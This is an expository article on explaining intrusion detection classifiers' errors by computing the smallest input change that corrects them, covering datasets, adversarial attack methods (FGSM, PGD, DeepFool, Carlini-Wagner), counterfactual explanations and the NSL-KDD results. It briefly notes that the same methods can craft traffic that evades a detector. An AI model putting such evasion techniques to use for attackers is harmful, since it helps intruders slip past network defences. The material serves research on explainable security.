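# Explaining the errors of intrusion detection models with adversarial perturbations

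## Intrusion detection models and their errors

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alert when activity looks hostile. The survey *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "intrusion detection" to a paper by James Anderson in the early 1980s and credits Dorothy Denning with the first functional design, in the mid-1980s. Many current systems contain a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples of benign and hostile traffic. These models can be very accurate, but the people who rely on them often cannot tell why a model raised an alert or missed an attack.

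One way to explain an intrusion detection classifier's error is to compute the smallest change to the data that would make the classification correct, and to treat the changed values as the reasons for the error. *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic, 2018) proposed this method, using mathematics from research on how to deceive classifiers.

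### From packets to a class

A network IDS (NIDS) monitors traffic, which travels as packets. Each packet is a short piece of data with a header that gives the sender, the receiver and the protocol. Many models take flow records as input instead of packets. A program creates each flow record by grouping the packets of one connection and summarising them in a single row of numbers and categories.

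In a hypothetical example, a company runs a script to check that a server is responding. The script opens a connection over TCP (the protocol that carries most web and mail traffic), gets the server's reply and closes the connection at once. Each connection takes about six packets and a few milliseconds, and the script makes 60 connections in two seconds. The record for the last one might contain a duration of 0 seconds, the protocol TCP, a service category, a few bytes in each direction, and a "count" of 60.

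The count comes from a group of recent connections, not from the connection's own packets. OpenML, a public repository of machine learning data, describes such "same host" features in one well-known family of datasets as statistics over connections to the same destination in the past two seconds. Editing one connection alone therefore cannot change the count in its row.

Before classification, software turns the categories into numbers and puts the features on a common scale. Marino and colleagues subtract each feature's mean in the training data and divide by its standard deviation. The classifier takes the resulting list of numbers, $x$, and returns a probability $p(y=k \mid x, w)$ for each class $k$, where $w$ denotes the trained parameters. For the monitoring script, it might return 0.30 for benign, 0.08 for a probe (a scan for weak points) and 0.62 for denial of service (DoS, an attack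 that floods a server until it cannot answer legitimate users). The model outputs the class with the highest probability, here DoS. The inputs where the most probable class changes form the model's decision boundary, and the script's record lies on the wrong side of it.

### False alarms and missed attacks

The script has set off a false alarm, or false positive, which means that the model classified benign traffic as an attack. In a missed attack, or false negative, the model classifies attack traffic as benign. The number of each error depends partly on the mix of traffic. One of the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* has about 2.24 million benign flows and 128,000 attack flows, so roughly 5.4% of its flows are attacks. Suppose a model receives 100,000 flows in this proportion, catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign flows (both rates are invented).

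| | Model's output: benign | Model's output: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign flows (94,600)** | 93,654 correct | 946 false alarms |
| **Attack flows (5,400)** | 270 missed attacks | 5,130 correct |

The model's accuracy is 98.8%, but about one alert in six is false. This share is much larger where attacks are rarer. If one flow in a thousand were hostile, the same model would raise 999 false alerts for every 95 correct ones. A model with several attack classes can also mistake a scan for a flood, in which case it still raises an alert, but with the wrong label.

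Alerts go to analysts in a security operations centre. According to Neupane and colleagues, these analysts escalate alerts, mitigate attacks, gather intelligence and carry out forensic work. A false alarm wastes their time on harmless traffic. At five minutes each, the 946 false alarms in the table would take almost 79 hours. A missed attack produces no alert, so at first nobody investigates it and the intruder carries on. Marino and colleagues give the example of a new kind of attack, absent from the training data, that the model classifies as normal, resulting in a breach.

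An analyst can identify a false alarm by investigating it, but a missed attack comes to light only if something else reveals it, perhaps weeks later. Methods that explain known errors, including the adversarial perturbation method, therefore need a source for the true class.

### The benchmark datasets

In research, the true class comes from benchmark datasets, in which every record carries a label. Marino and colleagues used NSL-KDD. According to IEEE's reference page *NSL-KDD*, four researchers released it in 2009 as a cleaned and rebalanced version of the data from the 1999 KDD Cup competition. Each record describes one connection by 41 features. The label is either normal or one of four attack families: denial of service, probe, remote to local (an outsider gains access to a machine) and user to root (an ordinary user gains administrator rights). The traffic is more than 25 years old,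 and the University of New Brunswick, which published the dataset, concedes that it may not represent real networks perfectly. The university does not currently offer the dataset for download.

UNSW, an Australian university, created the UNSW-NB15 dataset in 2015. UNSW reports that it contains 2,540,044 records with 49 features and nine types of attack, derived from 100 gigabytes of captured packets. A traffic generator mixed normal activity with synthetic attacks. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, describes two runs, one of 16 hours with an attack every second and one of 15 hours with ten attacks a second. The share of attacks in the dataset therefore reflects the generator's settings, not the traffic on any organisation's network.

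CIC-IDS2017 is two years newer. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* reports that a review of eleven earlier datasets found most of them out of date and unreliable. TIB, a German science library, lists more than two million flows in CIC-IDS2017, a quarter of which belong to 14 types of attack. Several later papers document errors in the dataset, including label errors. InSDN, from 2020, covers software-defined networks, in which a central controller tells the switches where to send traffic. Its attacks include some that such a controller makes possible.

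### Inputs that make a model fail

The technique behind the 2018 proposal began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could arbitrarily alter a network's output, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In network traffic, an attacker might hold each connection of a flood open for three extra seconds, and the model might then classify the flood as benign.

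People were puzzled at first that small changes to a model's input could have large effects on its output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the small changes simply add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every input by a tiny $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This is a large shift for an image with thousands of pixels. A flow record has only dozens of features, so the effect is smaller, though it does not go away.

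Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows from this argument. It takes the gradient of the model's loss $J$ (a number that grows as the output moves away from the true class $y$) with respect to the input, and shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. It needs one step only, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes the price: FGSM underestimates how badly a model can fail in the worst case.

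Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the input back into a permitted region around the original, such as the region where no feature has changed by more than $\epsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

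Both attacks need white-box access, which means that whoever runs them knows the model's internals and can compute gradients. With black-box access one sees only what goes in and what comes out. This is a weaker position but not a hopeless one, since adversarial examples made for one network often work on another with different training data. (The literature on explanation also calls a model a "black box" when people cannot follow its workings. An engineer can have full white-box access to a model that is a black box in this sense, and usually does.)

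### The attack turned round

An attacker starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for a nearby one that it misclassifies. Marino and colleagues reverse this search, starting from a misclassified record and looking for the nearest one that the model assigns to the original's true class. They call the result a modified sample (here, a modified record). The difference between it and the original is the minimal change under a stated measure of distance, and they use this difference to explain the error. If the model classifies the monitoring script's record as benign once its duration rises from 0 to 3 seconds and its count falls from 60 to 35, the short duration and high count led to the misclassification. The method does not change the model and works for any classifier that has gradients. The same computation can also turn a correctly classified record into one that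 deceives the classifier, which is one reason why Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, call explainability in security a double-edged sword.

A year earlier, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on data protection law, described explanations of the same form. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of how an input would have to differ for the model to give another output. In its example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. For the script, the explanation would be, "The model classified this connection as DoS; had it lasted 3 seconds, with 35 recent connections to the same host instead of 60, the model would have classified it as benign." Such a statement describes how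 the output depends on facts about the input, without describing the model's internal logic. Several such statements can be true of the same record.

Wachter and colleagues saw the link with adversarial attacks and called the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class "a counterfactual by a different name". But they cautioned that the standard attacks tend to change many variables slightly, while people would rather hear about two or three. They also cautioned that the altered input may be something that could not exist, which for network traffic means a record that no real packets would produce.

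### What contributed, and what would have made it right

The better-known explanations of single outputs are feature attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Suppose the average DoS probability over some reference data is 0.20. For the script's record, an attribution might divide the difference between 0.20 and 0.62 into +0.25 for count, +0.08 for service, +0.12 for duration and −0.03 for everything else. Three attribution methods recur in work on intrusion detection.

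SHAP produces scores of this kind. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's expected output when no features are known, then reveal the features one at a time and record how much each changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the starting value and the actual output.

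*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only black-box access to the model. LIME generates many altered versions of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores.

Integrated Gradients needs the gradients and a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiply each feature's total by the feature's difference from its baseline value. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline. A flow record has no equally obvious baseline, though the average benign record could be used.

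Integrated Gradients and SHAP can explain the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and input values of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation that underlies SHAP splits it equally between the two. The researchers acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

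Even in a very simple detector, the features that contributed to an output can differ from those in the minimal change that would correct it. Suppose the attack score is 0.5 × count + 0.5 × error rate, with both features standardised so that 0 is average, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds 1. A benign record with a count of 3 and an average error rate scores 1.5, which causes a false alarm. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean, so the count receives all 1.5 and the error rate receives 0.

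The nearest point on the decision boundary, in straight-line distance, has a count of 2.5 and an error rate of −0.5. Both features change by the same amount because they have the same weight. Reaching the boundary by lowering the count alone would require a move of 1, compared with about 0.71 when both features change. The error rate therefore makes up half of the minimal change, although it was not unusual in this record. An analyst who read the minimal change as a list of what was odd about the connection would look for failed connections and find an ordinary number of them.

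## Computing the smallest change that corrects an error

Finding the nearest record that the model would classify correctly is an optimisation problem. It can be solved by hand for a linear model, but a neural network needs an iterative search. In both cases the answer depends on the distance measure, so the same error can have several explanations.

### The constrained problem

Let $x_0$ be the misclassified record, $\hat{y}$ its true class and $\hat{x}$ the modified record. Marino and colleagues start from this problem:

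$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; (\hat{x}-x_0)^T Q\, (\hat{x}-x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k p(y=k \mid \hat{x}, w) = \hat{y}, \quad x_{\min} \le \hat{x} \le x_{\max}.$$

The expression to minimise is a squared distance defined by $Q$, a symmetric matrix that the user chooses so that every non-zero change has a positive squared distance. If $Q$ is the identity matrix, the result is the squared straight-line distance, or the sum of the squared changes. A diagonal $Q$ gives each feature its own weight, and off-diagonal entries make the effect of changing one feature on the squared distance depend on how the others change.

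The class condition requires the model to output the true class, not just a different one. If the monitoring script has set off a DoS alert, a search for any change of class might end at a record the model classifies as a probe, which would still be a false alarm.

The bounds $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values of each feature in the training data. Marino and colleagues include them to keep the modified record inside the domain of the data, but the bounds limit each feature separately. A single six-hour connection in the training data allows every modified record to last up to six hours, whatever its packet counts, and the bounds don't enforce protocol rules. When a bound rules out the smallest change that would correct the error, a larger one is needed. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers,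 notes that such limits typically increase the size of the minimal change.

Features come in different units, which would distort the distance if they were left unscaled. In raw units, adding 1,000 bytes to a connection adds a million to the squared distance, while moving an error rate from 0 to 1 adds only 1. The search would therefore barely change the byte counts and put nearly all the change into the rates. Standardising the features, as Marino and colleagues do, prevents this. Using the identity matrix as $Q$ on standardised features gives the same distance as using a diagonal matrix of inverse variances as $Q$ on the raw ones.

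### A linear detector on paper

Suppose a detector uses three standardised features and computes

$$f(x) = 2 \cdot \text{count} - \text{duration} - \text{login} - 0.5,$$

with a positive score meaning attack. Login is a flag that equals 1 if someone logged in successfully and 0 otherwise, but for now it can pass for an ordinary number. The monitoring script's record is (1.0, −0.2, −0.3). Its score is 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the detector raises a false alarm.

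A linear score has the form $f(x) = w^T x + b$, here with $w = (2, -1, -1)$. The nearest benign record lies at the boundary, where $f = 0$, so the change $r = \hat{x} - x_0$ must satisfy $w^T r = -f(x_0)$. Minimising $r^T Q r$ under this condition with a Lagrange multiplier shows that $r$ must be a multiple of $Q^{-1}w$. The condition then fixes the multiple:

$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{w^T Q^{-1} w}\, Q^{-1} w.$$

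If $Q$ is the identity, this becomes $-f(x_0)\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$, the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derived for attacks on image classifiers. Geometrically, it drops a perpendicular from the record to the boundary. For the script, $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 6$ and

$$r = -\tfrac{2}{6}\,(2, -1, -1) = (-0.67,\; 0.33,\; 0.33).$$

Count changes twice as much as either of the others, so an analyst would conclude that the detector raised the alert mainly because of the many recent connections.

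Undoing the standardisation gives the change in real units. Suppose count has a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 37.5, and duration has a mean of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9 seconds. Count then falls from 60 to 35, and duration rises from 0 to 3 seconds. The login flag rises from 0 to 0.09, which is meaningless because the flag in a real record is either 0 or 1.

The change given by the formula moves the input exactly onto the boundary, where the score is zero and the classes tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 to cross the boundary. This brings the script's score to −0.04, so the model classifies it as benign.

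With more than two classes, the true class must score higher than every other class, and each comparison adds a linear condition. The nearest point may lie where two boundaries meet, so dropping a perpendicular to one boundary is not always enough. The problem is still a convex quadratic programme with a single solution, which standard software can find exactly. One of the two classifiers Marino and colleagues tested was linear and had three classes, so its modified records can be checked against the exact solution.

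The counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues have a closed form too. Instead of imposing a class condition, they penalise the squared gap between the model's output and a target. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solve this version for a linear score. Their solution simplifies to

$$r = \frac{s - f(x_0)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

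where $s$ is the target score and $\lambda$ the weight on the distance. It points in the same direction as the DeepFool change but is shorter. With $s = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, the script's score falls only to 0.5, and the record reaches the boundary only as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. (Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the two changes coincide at $\lambda = \lVert w \rVert^2/(\lVert w \rVert^2 - 1)$, but this does not follow from their formula. With that value the script's score would stop at 0.33.) The resemblance carries over to neural networks. On two public datasets, they found average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.93 between the feature changes from the two methods.

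### How the distance changes the explanation

The detector and the record stay the same in every row of the following table. Only the measure of distance differs.

| Distance | Count | Duration | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ = identity | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| $Q$ = diag(4, 1, 1) | −0.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| $Q$ = inverse covariance | −0.62 | +0.52 | +0.24 |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
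| L∞ (largest single change) | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Each of the five changes brings the score to exactly zero. If the penalty for changing count is four times as large as before, duration and login come first in the explanation. The larger penalty might be reasonable, since editing one connection cannot change its count.

Under the L1 distance, only the count feature changes. Each unit of count lowers the score by 2, and each unit of duration or login lowers it by 1, so changing count alone gives the smallest total change. The L∞ distance measures only the largest change to any feature, so the other features can change by the same amount as count without increasing the distance. All three therefore change by half a unit.

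The inverse covariance row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as smaller if it follows correlations in the data. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) describes it as a way to avoid unrealistic combinations of features. In this row, the assumed correlation between count and duration is −0.6, so busy hosts tend to have short connections, and all other correlations are zero. Duration now moves more than twice as far as login, although the detector gives them the same weight. With this distance, even a feature that the detector ignores can appear in the minimal change if it correlates with one that the detector uses.

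A diagonal $Q$ can make any change minimal, provided the change reaches the boundary and moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score. Setting each diagonal entry of $Q$ to $|w_i / r_i|$ does this. A person could therefore choose $Q$ so that duration, or login, accounts for nearly all of the change. Only the directions stay fixed, so count always falls and duration and login always rise.

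Wachter and colleagues observed the same effect in a small trained network with 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would make the network predict an average grade. With race fixed at its original value, they found the following changes for one student whose predicted grade was above average.

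| | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared straight-line distance, raw features | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared straight-line distance, normalised features | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| L1 distance, normalised features | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The GPA of −1.6 is impossible. It arises because GPA has a much smaller range than the exam score, so a large change in GPA looks small in raw units. Normalising fixes this. The L1 distance then leaves the GPA unchanged, so the explanation is one short sentence about the exam.

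For the L1 distance, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the training values from their median. Outliers affect the MAD less than they affect the standard deviation. This is useful for network traffic, where a few very long connections can inflate the standard deviation of duration so much that an extra minute adds almost nothing to the distance. But if more than half of the records have a duration of 0, the MAD is also 0 and the formula divides by zero, so such features would need another scale.

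The quadratic distance does not produce sparse changes, in which only a few features move. Every feature with a non-zero weight moves at least slightly, unless a bound prevents it or $Q$ links the features. Marino and colleagues at one point describe their aim as finding the "minimum number of modifications", but their objective measures the size of the changes, not their number. The review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the L0 distance counts the changed features. For the script, L0 gives a three-way tie, because lowering count by 1, raising duration by 2 or raising login by 2 would each correct the error alone. *GeCo* (2021) uses a weighted mixture of L0, L1 and L∞, which can break such ties.

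L0, the number of inputs changed, has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first search for a small change measured by straight-line distance. They then freeze the input that contributes least to that change and repeat until the search fails. Applied to the script, their procedure would freeze duration, then login, leaving a decrease of 1 in count as the only change.

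Marino and colleagues do not report which $Q$ they used. They standardised the features to make the distance independent of scale, which suggests that $Q$ was the identity matrix. If so, their explanations depend on treating a change of one standard deviation as equally large in every feature.

### The version for gradient descent

For a neural network, the class condition is hard to handle with ordinary deep learning software, because the most probable class changes in jumps. Marino and colleagues move the condition into the objective:

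$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \alpha\, I_{(\hat{x},\hat{y})}\, H(\hat{y}, p(y \mid \hat{x}, w)) + (\hat{x}-x_0)^T Q\, (\hat{x}-x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\min} \le \hat{x} \le x_{\max}.$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that class, so it falls as that probability rises. The indicator $I$ equals 1 while the model's output is wrong and 0 once it is right, and $\alpha$ weights the cross-entropy against the distance. According to *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), minimising a sum of a prediction term and a distance term is the most common way to compute counterfactuals.

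While the model is wrong, the cross-entropy term pushes the record towards the true class at each step of gradient descent, and the distance term pulls it back towards the original record. Once the model is right, only the distance term remains. For the script's record, suppose the detector turns its score into an attack probability of $1/(1+e^{-f})$, and take $\alpha = 3$, $Q$ as the identity and a step size of 0.05. The score starts at 2.00 and goes through 1.21, 0.59, 0.15, −0.15, 0.07, −0.20 and 0.02. The record crosses the boundary on the fourth step, then the distance term pulls it back across, and it continues to hover at the boundary.

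Without the indicator, the cross-entropy would keep changing the record after it was correctly classified, because the loss can still fall when the benign probability is 51%. The script's record would end at a score of −0.80, after a change 40% longer than necessary. The indicator therefore makes the change close to minimal, but the final step may leave the record on either side of the boundary. A careful implementation would store the correctly classified record nearest to the original, or gradually shrink the steps. Marino and colleagues do not say which record they keep.

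Other algorithms use similar switches. *humancompatible.train*, a 2025 paper on software for constrained optimisation, describes a method that takes a step on the constraint when the violation exceeds a tolerance and a step on the objective otherwise. In Marino and colleagues' method, the distance affects every step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) fixes the length of the change at each step, then multiplies it by $1+\gamma$ if the class has not yet flipped and by $1-\gamma$ if it has. Near the boundary the length alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps multiplies it by $1-\gamma^2$, so it slowly decreases.

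The weight $\alpha$ must be large enough for the search to reach the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$, the script's record stops at a score of 0.29, where the gradients of the objective's terms cancel, and the detector still raises the alert. The objective is lowest at the boundary even for this $\alpha$, because the cross-entropy term vanishes there, but gradient descent cannot find the drop because the indicator contributes no gradient. For this detector, reaching the boundary requires $\alpha$ to exceed $4f(x_0)/\lVert w \rVert^2$, or 1.33 for the script. A record with twice the score would need twice the weight, so one fixed $\alpha$ may correct the mild errors in a dataset and fail on the severe ones.

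Too large a weight also causes problems. Carlini and Wagner, who use a similar weight $c$ in attacks on image classifiers, found that when $c$ is large, the first steps are often greedy and change the class in the easiest way, regardless of distance. On images of handwritten digits, with the objective they found most effective, attacks rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded for $c$ above 1, but the changes were larger above 1. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest value that works and find it by binary search, separately for each input.

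They also compared seven ways to express the class condition and called cross-entropy the worst. With one way of enforcing the pixel limits, the average change in their middle difficulty setting was 4.35 with cross-entropy, about 25% larger than the 3.47 with their preferred alternative. That alternative uses the gap between the highest rival class's raw score and the target's. The gap shrinks to zero at the boundary and stays there, so it needs no separate indicator. Marino and colleagues add the indicator to cross-entropy, which removes the push beyond the boundary but not any greediness before it. Nobody in these studies compared the two methods on flow records, so it is unknown how much of the 25% difference would remain there.

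Marino and colleagues do not report $\alpha$, which solver they used or how they enforced the bounds. Of these, the solver may matter least. Carlini and Wagner got solutions of identical quality from plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam (an optimiser that adapts its step sizes), though Adam was much faster. Wachter and colleagues likewise found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well.

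Each feature must stay within its permitted range. The simplest approach is projected gradient descent, which clips the features after each step, but this disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can leave a feature stuck far outside its range, because the gradient there is zero. Carlini and Wagner also tried writing each input as a smooth function whose values always stay within the range, which avoids both problems.

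### Flags, protocols and services

Gradient descent changes features continuously, but a login flag is 0 or 1 and a protocol is TCP or UDP. Marino and colleagues therefore round the record before it enters the indicator. This works because the optimiser never differentiates the indicator. The cross-entropy and the distance still use the unrounded values, and the search continues until the model classifies the rounded record correctly.

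For the script, the earlier change raised the login flag to 0.09. Rounding returns the flag to 0, the score goes back up to 0.33, and the indicator stays at 1. The search therefore continues until the changes in count and duration are large enough on their own. The rounded change is (−0.8, 0.4, 0), which gives a count of 30 and a duration of 3.6 seconds. Switching the flag to 1 would also make the record benign, but that is a change of 3.63 in standardised units, far larger than the change in count and duration.

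Rounding makes sense for a flag. For a category such as the service, its effect depends on the encoding, which Marino and colleagues do not describe. If each service has a number, with 12 for web traffic, 13 for mail and 40 for file transfer, then mail counts as close to web traffic and file transfer as far from it, only because of their order in the list. If each service has its own 0/1 column, rounding can produce a connection with two services, or with none, as when values of 0.4 and 0.4 both become 0.

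Wachter and colleagues avoid these problems by running the search once for each possible value of the discrete feature, with the feature fixed at that value, and keeping the closest result. They needed two runs per student because race had two values in their data. A detector with three protocols and 60 services would need 180 runs per record, which may be acceptable for a few puzzling alerts but not for thousands. Carlini and Wagner round pixel values only after the search. If rounding undoes the change of class, they adjust one pixel at a time until the class changes again. They count an attack as successful only if it works on the rounded image.

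### Curved boundaries

With a linear detector, a record has one nearest benign record under straight-line distance, and gradient descent with suitable settings will approach it. A neural network's boundary can bend, and benign regions can lie on several sides of a record. Suppose a network classifies the script as benign if its count falls by 0.9 or its duration rises by 0.5, but the attack score first increases slightly as the duration grows. Gradient descent avoids that increase, lowers the count instead and stops at a change of 0.9. This is a local minimum, because no small adjustment improves it, even though the change of 0.5 in duration is smaller. The analyst therefore sees an explanation based on the count, although the nearest benign record differs in duration.

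The usual remedy is to search several times from different starting points. Wachter and colleagues start from random values and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the other solutions as additional counterfactuals. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball around the original input whose radius is the size of the smallest change found so far, but neither procedure is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

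To find the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the network by a linear model at the current point, apply the closed-form solution, move to the resulting point and repeat until the class changes. The method is fast but greedy, and they note that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. On one digit classifier, their average change was 0.20 of the size of the input, compared with 0.25 for an older method that minimises a penalised sum and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. Their method took 0.11 seconds per image, while the older one took more than 4. Even a careful optimisation can therefore return a "minimal" change that is a quarter longer than necessary, and this can be detected only when a better search finds a smaller one.

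Finding a change that corrects the error shows that the smallest such change is no larger. Proving that no smaller change works requires a lower bound, which can be computed for some networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the distance to the boundary has a closed form in each region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* uses this to compute lower bounds, which sometimes equal the size of the change found by an attack, proving that change minimal. The neural network that Marino and colleagues tested had ReLU units, but they did not compute lower bounds.

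Gradients can also vanish. Carlini and Wagner examined networks trained to produce class probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients became exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Searches based on cross-entropy stalled, and using the scores from before the conversion to probabilities solved the problem. The search could stall in the same way on an intrusion detector that is very confident in its wrong answer.

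### Models without gradients

Decision trees classify a record through a series of tests, such as whether the count exceeds 50. A tiny change in a feature usually alters none of the results, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees and have the same problem, so the method of Marino and colleagues does not apply to them directly.

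An exact search is easy for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box in feature space, for example all records with a count above 50 and a duration below one second. If $Q$ is diagonal, a program can find the nearest point of a box one feature at a time, so it can check every leaf with the right class and keep the closest point. In an ensemble of a hundred trees, the boxes overlap, and there are soon too many combinations to check.

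One can instead restore a gradient by replacing each sharp test with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 near the threshold. One must then run the modified record through the original trees, because the smooth version may classify it differently near the boundary. *FOCUS* (2019) computes counterfactuals for tree ensembles by optimisation and works with any differentiable distance. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, describes tests of FOCUS on 12 models: a decision tree, a random forest and a boosted ensemble for each of four datasets.

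*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) needs only the model's output class. The search starts from any record with the desired class, estimates the direction of the boundary from how the model classifies nearby records, and takes a step. It then moves back towards the original record until it meets the boundary again, and repeats. The method works with black-box access and with tree models, but it requires many queries, and its estimate of the direction is valid only near the boundary.

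One can also skip the search and look through existing data. The R package *counterfactuals*, presented in a 2023 paper, includes a method, NICE, that finds the most similar correctly classified record. By default it uses the Gower distance, which handles numbers and categories together, but the user can substitute another measure, such as the number of features that differ. For the script, NICE would start from a real benign connection that the detector classified as benign. Because that connection is real, its combination of feature values is certainly possible, but it may lie much further from the script than the decision boundary does, and it may differ in features that did not affect the alert.

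## What the method showed on the NSL-KDD benchmark

Marino and colleagues tried their method on two classifiers trained on NSL-KDD. They concluded that the changed features matched what a security expert would expect, and called the explanations satisfactory. Their evidence is mostly a few charts of average changes, and some features in those charts are almost as common in normal traffic overall as in the errors.

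### Data and classifiers

The experiment covered normal traffic, denial of service and probes. It left out remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks, which have only 1,047 training records between them. The other three classes have 124,926 training records, which matches the class counts in *Towards an Efficient Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for Software-Defined Networks* (2018). Those counts also imply a test set of 19,590 records, but Marino and colleagues report 16,557 and do not explain the difference.

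The researchers may have dropped the attack types that appear in the test data but not in the training data. In *Extracting salient features for network intrusion detection using machine learning methods*, Staudemeyer and Omlin (2014) count 17 such types in KDD Cup 1999, the parent dataset of NSL-KDD. Leaving these types out would make the test set smaller and easier, and would remove the new kinds of attack that motivated the method.

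One classifier was linear, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network in which each unit combines all the outputs of the previous layer. Probes make up only 9% of the training records, so Marino and colleagues trained both models on small batches with equal numbers of records from each class. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test errors |
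|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.957 | 0.936 | about 1,060 |
| MLP | 0.995 | 0.955 | about 745 |

These accuracies are high for NSL-KDD. In *Learning to Detect* (Tauscher, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), an MLP trained to separate normal traffic from all four attack families reached only 77.9% accuracy. Its precision and recall imply about 360 false alarms and 4,600 missed attacks on the standard test set of 22,544 records. Part of the gap comes from the two families that Marino and colleagues left out. But even if this MLP missed all 2,954 attacks in those families, it still misclassified about 10% of the remaining records, more than twice the 4.5% in the 2018 experiment. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the omitted records are only one possible reason for the gap.

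With three classes, a model can make six kinds of error. Marino and colleagues show explanations for two of them, normal traffic classified as DoS and DoS traffic classified as normal. They do not report how many errors each group contains, or whether the errors came from the training data or the test data. The linear model made about 5,400 more errors on the training data than on the test data.

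### Reading an average difference

For each error, Marino and colleagues subtract the modified record $\hat{x}$ from the original $x_0$. A positive difference means that the feature was higher in the original, and a negative one means that it was lower. For the monitoring script and the three-feature linear detector, the differences are +0.67 standard deviations for count, −0.33 for duration and −0.33 for login. Marino and colleagues then average each feature's difference over all errors of the same kind and plot the averages. They read a positive average as "high" and a negative one as "low", so they would read the script's chart as "high count, low duration, low login".

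"Low" here means lower than in the modified record, not low for normal traffic. For example, a benign connection might last 20 seconds, 11 times the invented mean of 1.8 seconds, and have a count of 135 and an average login value. The same detector would give it a score of 3.5 and raise a false alarm. The differences would be +1.17, −0.58 and −0.58, so the chart would still show low duration as a reason for the error, although the connection was unusually long. The negative sign comes from the detector's weight for duration.

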